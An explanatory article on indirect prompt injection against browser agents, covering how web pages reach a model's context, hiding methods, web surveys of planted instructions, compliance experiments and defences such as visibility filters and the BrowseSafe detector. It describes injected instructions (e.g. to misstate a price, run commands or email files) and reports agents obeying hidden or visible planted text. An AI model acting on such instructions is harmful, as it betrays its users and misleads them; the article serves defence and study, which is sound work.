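# Prompt injection through web pages: why text labelled untrusted still affects an AI agent's decisions

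## How a web page becomes part of a model's input

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes instructions into a web page, an email or a document, and a model later reads it while doing a task for somebody else. If the model follows the instructions, the attacker has influenced the software without having access to it.

A browser agent is an AI model that reads web pages and acts on them for a user by clicking, typing and navigating. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas are two products of this kind. Browser agents are exposed to prompt injection because their tasks require them to read pages written by strangers. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) divides such a product into a user interface, an agent service that includes the model, and a browsing environment. Between the browser and the model, software called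 a context builder selects, converts, labels and orders what the model receives. The context is all the text and images available to the model when it produces its next output.

Many context builders label page text as untrusted, meaning that its author has no authority to instruct the agent. The text can still change what the model says or does, partly because of how language models process their input. Even with a perfect model, an agent that has to find out what a subscription costs must let the page affect its answer.

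### Origin of the term

Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" a day after Riley Goodside posted odd results from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Goodside had asked the model to translate a sentence that contained a command, and the model followed the command. It did so even when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks.

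Willison traced the problem to developers' programs, which joined a fixed instruction and a stranger's text into one string. He compared this with SQL injection, an old attack in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database runs part of that input. Programs can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, and Willison hoped for a model interface that would allow the same. In April 2023 he added that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

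In those examples the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text where an application will retrieve it. One of the targets was Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. Instructions on the page affected the assistant even when the user could not see them.

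### From the server to the screen

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small home test that shows how text on a web page reaches a model. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections that priced an annual subscription at £52. The page also contained six instructions for AI readers, five of them hidden from human visitors. One of the six asked the model to say that the subscription was free. The others asked for actions, such as running a command or emailing Saxton's configuration files to an outside address. Suppose a user of such a page asks an agent what the subscription costs.

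The browser requests the page, and a server returns headers (short lines of technical information) and a body, usually written in HTML. The site's operator controls both, but other people often write some of the text in the body, such as a seller's listing, a job advertisement or a comment. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) confirmed 15,387 instructions on public sites that were aimed at AI systems. Site operators had placed 78.4% of them, 20.1% were in third-party content that a platform hosted, and 1.4% were in users' comments and posts. These shares are a poor guide to danger, because many of the operators' instructions were meant to keep data-collecting bots away, while an attacker who wants to reach a reputable site's visitors may only be able to post a comment.

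The browser builds the Document Object Model, or DOM, a tree of the page's elements, from the HTML. The site's scripts then alter the tree and may fill in prices, fetch reviews or insert advertisements. Some of this content arrives in iframes, which are embedded pages that often come from another company's server. Khodayari and colleagues waited 30 seconds after loading each page before inspecting it, so that such scripts could finish. Once the scripts have finished, the DOM of an ordinary shop page can hold text from the shop, its customers and several advertisers.

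Next, the browser applies the site's styling rules and draws the page. A rule can hide an element by turning off its display, shrinking it to one pixel, moving it outside the window, giving its text the same colour as the background or covering it with another element. The text stays in the DOM in each case. The DOM also contains programmers' comments and the text descriptions of images. Legitimate sites use the same rules to hide closed menus, error messages that haven't been triggered and text meant only for screen readers. The window also shows only the part of the page the user has scrolled to. On nearly every page, therefore, the DOM contains more than the screen shows, with or without an attacker.

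### From the browser to the model

The context builder now has to convert the page into a form the model can read. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) distinguishes agents that read screenshots, agents that read the HTML or DOM, and agents that read the accessibility tree. The accessibility tree, which browsers maintain for screen readers, lists each element's role (button, link, heading), name and state, and leaves out most of the decoration. *WebWorld* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for research on text-based web agents.

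*Region4Web* (2026) describes how BrowserGym, a research toolkit, turns a web page into text. A program gets the accessibility tree from Chrome through the browser's debugging interface, removes the nodes that have no accessible content, and writes each remaining node as an indented line with an identifier, a role, a name and a value. The agent can then act on a node by citing its identifier.

The accessibility tree does not exactly match what a person sees on the screen, even on an honest page, and the site's author controls the differences. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) prints the code behind a text box labelled "Total Weight (kg)". A person sees that label, an asterisk, and the words "Your answer" in the box. The HTML runs to more than 100 lines, which the accessibility tree reduces to two entries. Those entries include the phrase "Required question", which the site's author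 attached to the asterisk for screen readers and which sighted visitors don't see. They omit "Your answer" because the HTML marks those words as hidden from screen readers.

A screenshot comes closer to what the user sees, but it leaves out everything below the visible part of the page. Some agents receive both a screenshot and a text version of the page. *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) prints developer instructions that give the model an accessibility tree and a numbered screenshot, and tell it that an element in the tree may be missing from the screenshot.

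Saxton's system used neither. Its text extractor read the HTML and kept the text nodes, which are the stretches of writing between tags, without applying any styling or checking which words a visitor could see in a browser. It left out two of the six instructions because one was in a programmer's comment and the other in an image description. It kept the other four, which were a block hidden by the styling, white text on a white background, a one-pixel element, and a visible note. These reached the model as ordinary page text, with nothing to distinguish them from the collection days.

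After the page's text is extracted, the context builder may add a trust label, such as a tag around the text or a sentence before it that identifies it as web content. The builder's author writes this label but not the text it marks, which still comes from strangers.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model receives its text as a single sequence of tokens, which are numbers standing for words, parts of words or special markers. OpenAI (2025) published the format that its gpt-oss models use, and the guide shows how the pieces join. Each message opens with a marker and a header that names a role. Another marker introduces the content, and a closing marker follows it. These role tags come in five kinds:

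| Role | What the message carries |
|---|---|
| System | Basic settings, such as the current date |
| Developer | The application's instructions and its list of tools |
| User | Typically the user's request |
| Assistant | The model's own output, including its calls to tools |
| Tool | What a tool returned |

The guide's worked example is a question about the weather in San Francisco. The sequence starts with the system settings, then the developer's request for a friendly tone and a list of three available functions. The user's question follows, then the model's reasoning, its call to a weather function, and the function's reply that it is sunny and 20 degrees. A last marker opens the assistant's next message, and the model continues from there. For the subscription question, the text of the council page would replace the weather report, with the £52 and the request to call it free a few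 lines apart.

When instructions conflict, OpenAI's guide gives the system role the highest priority, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool. Page text that arrives as a tool's output therefore ranks lowest. But the application assigns the role, and some applications have given outside text a higher one. OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), a public description of how its models should behave, described the user role as being for end users' input "or a catch-all for data". If a context builder pastes a page into the user's message, the page's text gets the same tag as the user's own words.

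The ranking also differs from a permission check in ordinary software, where a program can refuse to run a command that came from the wrong place. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this argument in the Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Inside a model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". The model computes each new token from all the tokens before it, including the role tags. Training can teach a model to give the tags weight, but only imperfectly. David C concludes that methods for marking text as data overlay a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that lacks it, and that nobody may ever fully fix prompt injection as developers can fix SQL injection. He bases this on how models are built and does not estimate how often an attack on a particular agent will succeed.

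The model outputs an answer or an action. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a planning model that uses page content to decide what to do next. If the agent clicks a link, a new page loads and the context builder runs again. Vardanyan notes that some agents keep every earlier page in the context while others compress the history. If an agent keeps every page, a sentence from the first page is still part of the input when the agent fills in a form on the fifth.

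### Informing, misinforming and redirecting

The page is supposed to inform the answer. The agent reads £52 on the page and reports £52. Any defence that stopped page text from influencing the output would also stop the agent from reporting that figure, and so make the agent useless for the task.

A page can also make an agent give a wrong answer while it still works on the user's question. An instruction in the page can cause this, and Greshake and colleagues listed several versions, including false summaries, suppressed sources and undisclosed advertising. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, the security firm Trail of Bits reports that its testers used a text file on GitHub and a PDF to make agents claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, or recommend a company that does not exist.

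A page can also mislead a model without giving it any instructions. For example, it could falsely state, in hidden text or in plain view, that a subscription is free. Authors disagree on whether that counts as prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues use the term only when a model follows embedded instructions. Zhang and colleagues begin their definition with the introduction of untrusted data into an agent's context, which is broad enough to include a false price. The narrower meaning is more useful here because it shows where trust labels stop helping. A model that treats the whole page as data and follows no commands in it can still repeat the false price.

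The third effect is redirection, in which the model does something the user never asked for, either instead of the task or alongside it. In one Trail of Bits test, the user asked for a summary of a page, and the agent opened a link that silently logged the user into an account the attacker controlled. Parker lists unwanted financial transactions and the theft of sensitive data as possible results. Redirection depends on the model treating a stranger's text as an instruction, which a trust label is meant to prevent.

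Once an agent has permission to act, misinforming it can do as much damage as redirecting it. Suppose the user tells the agent to subscribe if the price is below £60, and the page shows a false price of £52. The agent subscribes, even though it is following only the user's instructions.

Saxton asked about the bins in three ways, one of them through an agent that could run commands and send email. Each time, the model gave the right price, listed the four instructions it had received as untrusted text, and carried out none of them. A check afterwards found no new files, tasks, messages or agents. The test used one page in one person's wording, so it is not evidence of how often attacks succeed in general. Saxton does not rely on such refusals as a security control, because the model chooses whether to refuse.

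### What the context builder decides

The person writing a context builder first chooses the form in which the page reaches the model. A screenshot would have kept out most of Saxton's concealed text, but it would also have missed any price further down the page. The builder can then filter out text that a visitor cannot see, or text that resembles an attack, though it may also delete a menu that the agent needs. The remaining text needs a mark to show that it is untrusted. The mark's effect depends on the model and how its developer trained it, and most people who build agents can choose a model but cannot retrain one.

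Some text need not reach the model that chooses the agent's actions. Parker describes a design for Chrome that withholds iframes whose source is unrelated to the user's task. Another design sends untrusted text to a separate, quarantined model that can return only restricted answers. In Saxton's system, once the agent has read a page, a small program outside the model blocks any attempt to write, send or run anything for the rest of the session. All of these choices need testing together, and again whenever the extractor, the model or the agent's permissions change.

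## Choosing the form in which the page reaches the model

A context builder can pass on the same page in at least six forms: the accessibility tree, the screenshot, the raw response, HTML, plain text and a structured snapshot. The raw response is everything the server sent, including headers. HTML leaves out the headers but keeps the tags, attributes, scripts and programmers' comments. Plain text is what remains after a program strips the tags from the HTML. A structured snapshot is an outline, similar to the accessibility tree, that an automation tool generates from the rendered page. Playwright, Microsoft's tool for controlling browsers, can generate one designed for AI models.

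Nearly all of these forms include some text that visitors cannot see. They differ in how much they include and in whether they keep the clues, such as a comment marker or a style rule, that would let a model work out that the text was hidden.

| Form | Unseen material it passes on | Clues that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Raw response | Headers, comments, metadata, hidden elements | Header names, tags, attributes, styling written in the page |
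| HTML | Comments, metadata, hidden elements | Tags, attributes, styling written in the page |
| Plain text | Hidden elements | None |
| Accessibility tree | Image descriptions, notes for screen readers, text disguised by colour or size | Roles and names, but no colours or sizes |
| Structured snapshot | Much the same as the accessibility tree | Roles, nesting, which elements a user can operate |
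| Screenshot | Pixel changes too faint for a person to notice | None, but ordinary hidden text is absent |

How much the HTML reveals about a page's appearance depends on where the site keeps its styling. If the HTML includes the rule that makes a sentence white, the model can read that rule. Many sites keep their rules in a separate file, so their HTML contains only the name of a style, which may not indicate the colour.

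Browsers build the accessibility tree for screen readers, so they leave out any element that the site has set not to display or has marked as hidden from screen readers. They keep white text on a white background, because colour makes no difference to a listener, and they add image descriptions. The tree therefore omits some concealed instructions and presents others as ordinary text.

Saxton tested only the text extractor on his fake council page, and it delivered four of the six planted instructions. In his earlier tests, hidden text got through every text extractor he tried. The counts for the other forms follow from how browsers build them. HTML would have delivered all six instructions. An accessibility tree would have delivered three: the white text, the image description and the visible note. It would have dropped the programmer's comment, the block with its display turned off, and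 the one-pixel element, which Saxton had also marked as hidden from screen readers. A screenshot would have shown only the visible note, and only if the agent had scrolled to it.

Saxton's models obeyed none of the instructions, but two agents in a similar test acted on hidden text. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a five-question algebra quiz that testers saved as two PDFs, one of which had a sixth problem that readers could not see but software could extract. The testers asked Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for complete worked answers. Both solved the sixth problem too, although both had noticed something odd about the document.

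The content of the hidden text may explain the difference. Most of Saxton's instructions had nothing to do with bin collections, whereas an extra algebra problem fits naturally into a request to answer an algebra quiz. Both tests were small, and neither measures how often models behave this way, but they show that hidden text can survive extraction and affect a model's response considerably or not at all.

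### Where websites put instructions for AI systems

How much the choice of form matters depends on where real sites place prompt injections. Khodayari and colleagues produced the fullest survey so far. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, sites). They checked every page for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, which they had collected from research papers and news reports and expanded with synonyms.

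Tutorials and security articles contain the same phrases, so a match is weak evidence of a real injection. Two reviewers judged the matches, grouping near-identical ones so that one decision could cover many pages. They accepted every match in a header as genuine, because such phrases have no ordinary use there. The team added 3,346 matches from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet. The reviewers confirmed 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages, out of 31,206 matches in total.

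Such instructions are rare on the web as a whole. The Common Crawl part of the survey found them on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. They were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on smaller ones. Copies of 54 templates accounted for 95% of the total.

An instruction could count towards more than one purpose. The largest group, with 8,894 instructions, was meant to disrupt the reader, mostly by making it produce nonsense. Objections to the reuse of personal information or copyrighted work accounted for 4,093, and 3,096 were attempts to make bots reveal themselves. A further purpose, promoting a product, a source or a job candidate, accounted for 1,521. Only 13 were attempts to extract secrets.

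The survey's breakdown by carrier, meaning the part of the response that held the instruction, bears directly on the choice of form.

| Carrier | Instructions | Share | Forms that pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51% | Raw response |
| Ordinary page elements | 4,608 | 30% | Any, depending on how the site hides the text |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13% | Raw response, HTML |
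| Comments | 675 | 4% | Raw response, HTML |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1% | Raw response, HTML; page titles also reach some other forms |

Structured data here mostly means machine-readable summaries that sites write for search engines. Metadata includes the descriptions that social networks use for link previews. Browsers don't display structured data, metadata, headers or comments on the page, so visitors would never see about 70% of the instructions.

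In January 2026, the team loaded and inspected the pages where the 4,608 instructions in ordinary elements had been found. By then, 1,583 instructions had disappeared, and 86 were on pages that would not load. Of the 2,939 that remained, 2,703 failed the team's tests for visibility and 236 passed.

Low contrast between text and background was the most common hiding method, with 2,397 cases. Sites covered the text with another element in 1,860 cases, placed it outside the visible window in 1,802, shrank the lettering in 1,358 and shrank the whole element in 851. Many sites combined several methods. They turned off an element's display or visibility in only 281 cases. An accessibility tree reliably removes text hidden this way, but it ignores colour, size and overlap, so a context builder that relies on it to remove hidden text will miss the methods that sites use most.

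Some of these counts may be too high. The contrast test counted any text with a ratio below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines set for comfortable reading, so it could include faint but legible text. The test for text outside the window may also include sentences that a visitor could reach by scrolling.

The instructions also tend to stay up for a long time. Of the Common Crawl pages with an Internet Archive copy from three months earlier, 93% already had an instruction in that copy. The share was 77% for copies from six months earlier and about 66% for those from twelve. An agent that visits the same site regularly may therefore read the same instruction many times.

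The survey's keyword search misses instructions in other languages, disguised spellings, new wordings and text inside images. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the instructions tried to replace the model's task outright, but the search phrases were largely of that kind, so the figure is weak evidence about subtler attempts. For example, a false price with no command attached would not match any of the phrases. Common Crawl also misses most pages behind a login, and it can miss instructions that a site shows only to AI agents. The researchers treat their total as a lower bound.

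Thomas Brunner, Yu-Han Liu and Moni Pande of Google ran a similar search on several editions of Common Crawl in *AI threats in the wild* (2026). They looked for common phrases, had the language model Gemini judge whether each passage fitted the document around it, and then reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial phrase matches were harmless, often because the page was about prompt injection. The genuine instructions were mainly pranks, guidance on how to summarise the page, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away.

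A small number tried to steal data or delete files, and most of these looked like pranks or experiments by individual site owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's article gives no absolute numbers, so the increase may have started from a very low base. Its data also exclude most social media, where strangers write much of the text.

#### Instructions in headers

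Half of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected were in headers, but that share partly reflects how they built the collection. They found 1,700 of the 2,042 hosts by searching Censys for servers that matched their phrases. Common Crawl, where they did not select hosts this way, supplied only 285, including hosts with instructions outside the headers.

*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a later survey of headers alone, examined 217,097,223 responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 edition. Headers written for AI systems came from 7,959 sites, and 6,989 of those sites used one particular header to point agents to a file of information for language models. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks. A header addressed to an AI therefore usually just points it to information. It can still lead an agent to a page that the user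 never mentioned, and Andrews advises treating that page as new untrusted content.

Another 139 sites sent a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified it as one. Servers that can recognise an AI visitor could also send it a different page. A survey that collects pages with one crawler would miss what such a server sends to a browser agent.

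The tool that fetches the page determines whether headers reach the model. A browser agent that works from the accessibility tree or a screenshot does not receive them, but an agent that fetches pages with a command-line program may. Andrews tested three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that an everyday task such as checking whether a site was online could bring the headers into the context. The models did not act on the test headers by default. When the user's prompt gave the site some authority by telling the models to follow its directions, they obeyed the headers in seven of nine runs.

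### How often models comply with each form

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the form of a page affects how a model responds to the instructions in it. They removed duplicate instructions, chose one page for each remaining instruction, and drew 100 of those pages at random. They gave each page to 13 models as plain text, HTML, a raw response and a Playwright snapshot, and asked for a summary each time. The models ranged from one with under a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers read all 5,200 outputs to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction.

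Compliance was 3.9% on plain text, 1.1% on HTML, 1.1% on snapshots and 0.2% on raw responses. Each instruction appeared once in the sample, however many sites used it, so these percentages are not the chance that a model will obey the next instruction it reads on the web.

The paper attributes the difference to lost context. In HTML, a hidden instruction may sit inside an element sized to one pixel or inside a comment. A model can use this markup to recognize that the instruction is not part of the article. Converting the page to plain text removes the markup but keeps the instruction, which then looks like any other paragraph.

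The comparison between plain text and HTML supports this explanation fairly well. The plain text came from the HTML, so the HTML contained every instruction in the text, plus others, such as those in comments. Yet the models obeyed less when they read the HTML. But the markup also makes the input much longer, and an instruction may have less effect when it is a smaller part of the input. The experiment does not separate the effect of the clues from the effect of the length.

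Snapshot results are harder to interpret because a snapshot omits headers, comments and elements with their display turned off, so in some runs the instruction may never have reached the model. Plain text also omits headers and comments, so any sampled instruction placed there would have been missing. The 3.9% therefore probably understates how often models comply with instructions that reach them as plain text.

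#### Correcting for failed runs

Many runs on the longer forms produced no usable output because the page was too long for the model's context. The published percentages count those runs as ones where the model did not follow the injected instruction. A run without a summary is not evidence that the model can resist an instruction, so a fairer rate excludes these runs.

Each form had 1,300 runs. The 1.1% rate for HTML corresponds to 14 compliant runs, but 20.3% of the HTML runs failed. Excluding those leaves about 1,036 outputs and raises the rate to about 1.4%. For raw responses, dividing the 0.2% rate by 0.742, the share of runs that worked, gives about 0.3%, but this figure is sensitive to rounding. The totals in the paper imply only two compliant runs out of about 965, which is nearer 0.2%.

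| Form | Compliance, all runs | Failed runs | Compliance, usable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | about 4% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | about 1.4% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | about 1.1% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.2–0.3% |

Plain text still has by far the highest rate. However, the correction assumes that the failed runs would have gone the same way as the successful ones, which is unlikely because the small models had the most trouble with long inputs and were also the most compliant. They followed the instruction in 50 runs, 24 of them on plain text (8.0% of their 300 plain-text runs) and 26 on the other three forms. All 13 models together complied in only 30 runs on those three forms, so the small models account for 26 of the 30.

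Leaving out the failures therefore removes many of the runs in which compliance was most likely. The remaining outputs come disproportionately from models with larger context windows and from shorter pages, so the corrected rates for HTML and raw responses are probably still too low. A better comparison would use only the pages that a given model could read in all four forms. Someone choosing a form for a particular agent can run that comparison with the model the agent will use.

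Stronger models complied less often. The two closed-source models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, complied in five of their 800 runs and pointed out the injection in about a quarter, though in six outputs across all the models, the model identified an instruction and still followed it. The two closed-source models and the medium-sized ones almost never complied when the page was in any form other than plain text.

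The task also limited the harm an injected instruction could do, because the model only wrote a summary and had no tools to misuse. Khodayari and colleagues did not test whether an instruction would carry over into an agent's later actions.

### What a screenshot leaves in place

A screenshot avoids most of the hiding methods in the survey, because text that a person cannot see is generally missing from the picture too. *SnapGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks against agents that see only screenshots, describes two remaining ways to make an agent carry out an action that the attacker has chosen. The attacker can put an instruction on the page in plain view, or alter pixels in a way that changes the model's behaviour without any readable words.

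Text attacks and image attacks overlap. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods of detecting prompt injection, classifies known attacks by the forms they reach. An instruction that an attacker adds as a visible page element can appear in the screenshot, the accessibility tree and the HTML at once, so the attacker does not have to know which form the agent reads. Even altered pixels can arrive through the page's HTML, although they take effect only when the browser draws them.

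In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured how agents respond to instructions visible on the screen. They built working imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email service and Messenger, and prepared 306 test cases. Each case gave the agent a harmless task and showed it an attacker's request in a pop-up advertisement, an email or a chat message. A person would usually have spotted the request, but they assumed that the user had left the agent unsupervised.

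The researchers tested two kinds of agent. The computer-use agents ran on Anthropic's software, worked from screenshots and had full access to a simulated computer, including its files and command line. The browser agents ran on Browser Use, an open-source framework that gives the model both the page's elements and its image. A majority vote of three language models determined whether each agent had attempted the attacker's task and whether it had completed it. These verdicts matched human labels in 98% of cases for attempts and 95% for completions.

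Claude Sonnet 3.7 appeared in both groups. The table shows the share of test cases in which the model attempted the attacker's task, followed by the share in which it completed the task, averaged over three runs.

| Platform | Computer-use agent | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 47.8% / 31.7% | 100% / 100% |
| Booking.com | 59.4% / 36.7% | 100% / 98.3% |
| BBC News | 19.4% / 16.7% | 100% / 96.5% |
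| Messenger | 59.0% / 46.2% | 23.3% / 16.7% |
| Email | 38.5% / 37.2% | 41.7% / 36.7% |

The computer-use agent did better on the three sites with pop-ups, but this is weak evidence that screenshots are safer. Anthropic's software included its own defences against prompt injection, which Browser Use lacked, and the two groups were tested on different cases. Browser Use did better on Messenger, and the two were almost equal on email. The results do show that visible instructions can succeed against an agent that works from screenshots.

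The study's models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates describe an earlier generation. Other findings depend less on the particular model. An injected instruction worked whether it appeared in the agent's first view of an inbox or only later. A warning in the agent's standing instructions had no reliable benefit overall, lowering the success rate for some combinations of model and site and raising it for others.

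The user's task had a large effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when it had to reply to emails, but in 16.7% when it only had to summarise them. Cao and colleagues suggest that a request to send something looks plausible to an agent that is already writing messages. That explanation fits Howard's quiz, in which the hidden text asked for more of the same work. The difference between the two tasks also suggests that the summarising task in Khodayari and colleagues' experiment produced lower compliance than many agents' real work would.

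When an agent receives both a screenshot and a text form of a page, the model could in principle compare them and notice a sentence that appears in only one. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) includes a small test of this combination, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on an imitation calendar site. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 runs (8.7%) with the accessibility tree alone and in 11 of 105 (10.5%) with a screenshot added. This difference is well within what chance would produce, and a test of this size could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction. The result gives no reason to expect that adding a screenshot is enough to protect an agent. Visibility filters make the same comparison more systematically, using a program outside the model.

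### Fitting the form to the agent

The form of the page affects how well the agent does its job as well as how secure it is. *Read More, Think More* (2026) compared HTML with the accessibility tree on WorkArena, a set of tasks in workplace software. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed more tasks with HTML, while less capable open models often did worse with it. Models that could reason for longer before acting also made better use of the extra detail. The HTML in these tests included layout information, which ordinary HTML may lack when a site keeps its styling elsewhere. The researchers also formatted the text of the two forms differently, which could account for part of the gap.

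These results are consistent with the compliance figures. A strong model with a large context can use HTML both to do the task and to recognise text that is out of place. A small model may run out of context, and is also the most likely to obey injected instructions. A snapshot is a sensible compromise for such a model because, in Khodayari and colleagues' experiment, it had about the same compliance rate as HTML and far fewer failed runs. Plain text is short and simple to produce, but it removes every clue about where the words came from.

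Few browsing tasks require headers, comments or the summaries that sites write for search engines, so a builder can usually leave these out without losing much. Doing so also removes the places where the survey found about 70% of its instructions. This mainly stops website operators, who control those places. A stranger who writes a review, a listing or an email usually cannot set a header or restyle the page, and so has to put the instruction in the text that the user's agent reads to find its answer. Every form in use passes that text to the model.

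## Filtering hidden and suspicious text

A context builder can remove some text before the page reaches the model that chooses the agent's actions. A visibility filter removes text that a person could not see on the page. It does not analyze the text's meaning, so it misses every visible instruction. A detector blocks text whose content resembles an attack. It can catch visible instructions, but it also blocks some harmless pages.

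### Checking what a visitor can see

A visibility filter has to run inside a browser, because you often can't tell from the HTML alone which text is hidden. The browser combines all the style rules that apply to an element into its computed style, which contains the final values for properties such as colour, size and opacity. The filter reads these values for each piece of text in the DOM and checks them along with the element's position on the page.

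| Check | What it finds | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Elements the site has turned off | Closed menus use the same setting |
| Opacity | Transparent text | A transparent container hides everything inside it, so the filter must check the surrounding elements too |
| Size and clipping | Tiny lettering, one-pixel elements | Sites shrink text meant for screen readers in the same way |
| Position | Text placed off the page | Text further down the page is also outside the window until the user scrolls |
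| Contrast | Text in the background's colour | The background may be a photograph with no single colour |
| Occlusion | Text under another element | A cookie notice can cover a legitimate article |

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), a study of sites that send AI agents different text than they send people, applies most of these checks to each piece of text. It also looks for Unicode tag characters, which are invisible and can sit inside an ordinary sentence. Style checks can't find them because the element that holds them is visible, so a filter has to delete them by their character codes.

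### The Cognitive Firewall

In *The Cognitive Firewall*, Lan and Kaul (2026) describe a prototype with three layers. The first, called the Sentinel, is a visibility filter in a Chrome extension. It blocks the page if any text is in an element with an opacity below 0.1 or a font size close to zero. Gemini Nano, a small model built into Chrome, then checks the text for malicious content. In the second layer, a larger model on a server looks for manipulation and plans the agent's actions. The third layer blocks requests to unapproved sites, and requests that would change data when the user only asked for information.

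Lan and Kaul tested the prototype on 1,000 samples, about a third of them harmless. With the Sentinel alone, 86.9% of the attacks succeeded. Adding the server's model reduced this to 39.2%, and adding the third layer reduced it to 0.88%.

The Sentinel stopped 89 attacks, but 240 of the samples used styling to hide their text, so it missed more than 60% of the attacks it was designed to catch. One likely reason is that some samples placed text behind another element, which the published algorithm does not check. The prototype also does not check contrast, the most common hiding method in Khodayari and colleagues' survey, and cannot read text inside images.

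Lan and Kaul then ran 300 attacks designed to evade the defences. Some split an instruction across many page elements, some used polite business language, and some tried to send data to approved sites. The Sentinel stopped none of them, but the other two layers stopped 298.

The main reason to use the Sentinel is its speed. It took about 0.06 milliseconds on average, compared with 288 for the server's model, so it can quickly remove a few attacks before the slower check begins. That timing probably covers only the style checks, since a language model could hardly answer so quickly.

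Lan and Kaul report that the third layer blocked 1.7% of harmless tasks. They give no such figure for the Sentinel, so it is hard to judge how much it disrupts ordinary browsing. The disruption could be substantial, because the Sentinel blocks the whole page as soon as one element fails a check.

### Text that sites hide for good reasons

Hidden text is common on legitimate pages. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code. Even after filtering, it found hidden text in 4.9 million of them (3.4%), almost all of it in HTML comments. By comparison, Khodayari and colleagues found instructions aimed at AI systems on about eight web pages in a million. The two surveys covered different material, but the gap is wide enough to show that hidden text alone is poor evidence of an attack.

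A filter that drops hidden text therefore does less harm than one that blocks the page. If it drops a closed menu's text, the agent can still take one extra step and click the button that opens the menu. The text then becomes visible, and the context builder includes it the next time it runs.

Hidden labels for screen readers are harder to do without. A search button may show only a magnifying glass icon, with the word "Search" in a hidden label. A builder could keep short labels on buttons and form fields and drop other hidden text, but an attacker who controls the page can write those labels too.

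Comments and emails from strangers are normally visible, so stopping an instruction in one of them requires some judgement about what the text says.

### BrowseSafe

A detector gives a page or passage a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Its recall is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless pages it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Researchers often combine precision and recall into a single number called F1, which has a maximum of 1.

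Zhang and colleagues built BrowseSafe, a detector for browser agents, and a benchmark of 14,719 pages for training and testing it. They based the pages on anonymised material from a browser agent with millions of users. The benchmark includes 11 types of attack. Some attacks are in hidden parts of the page, such as comments and form fields. For others, a language model rewrote a visible paragraph, footer or table cell so that the instruction fitted the page's subject and style.

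The harmless pages also contain distractors, which are innocent elements that resemble attacks, such as hidden text for accessibility and hidden form fields that hold security codes. Without distractors, a detector could score well by treating pages with hidden fields as malicious. In tests of more than 20 models, three distractors reduced average accuracy from 90.2% to 81.2%.

BrowseSafe is a 30-billion-parameter language model that the researchers trained further on their own pages. It splits a long page into chunks and flags the whole page if it flags any chunk. On the test pages, it had 84.1% recall, 97.8% precision and an F1 of 0.904, and took less than a second. The best general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached an F1 of 0.863 but took at least 23 seconds. PromptGuard-2, a family of much smaller detectors from Meta, caught only about a fifth of the attacks.

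Zhang and colleagues say they set BrowseSafe's threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1%, but their other figures imply a rate of about 1.7% on the test pages. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless pages that a detector passes. Given its recall, BrowseSafe's balanced accuracy of 91.2% means it passed about 98.3% of the harmless pages.

The researchers also trained versions of the detector without certain kinds of example, then tested them on those examples. F1 was 0.935 on unfamiliar websites, 0.863 on unfamiliar types of attack and 0.788 on unfamiliar placements in the page. The last result is the most worrying because attackers choose the placement.

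Across all the models, attacks in hidden elements were easier to detect than attacks rewritten into visible text, so detectors work best on text that a visibility filter could have removed anyway. Average accuracy was also higher on explicit commands (84.9%) than on instructions disguised as ordinary content (74.6%).

### WebSentinel

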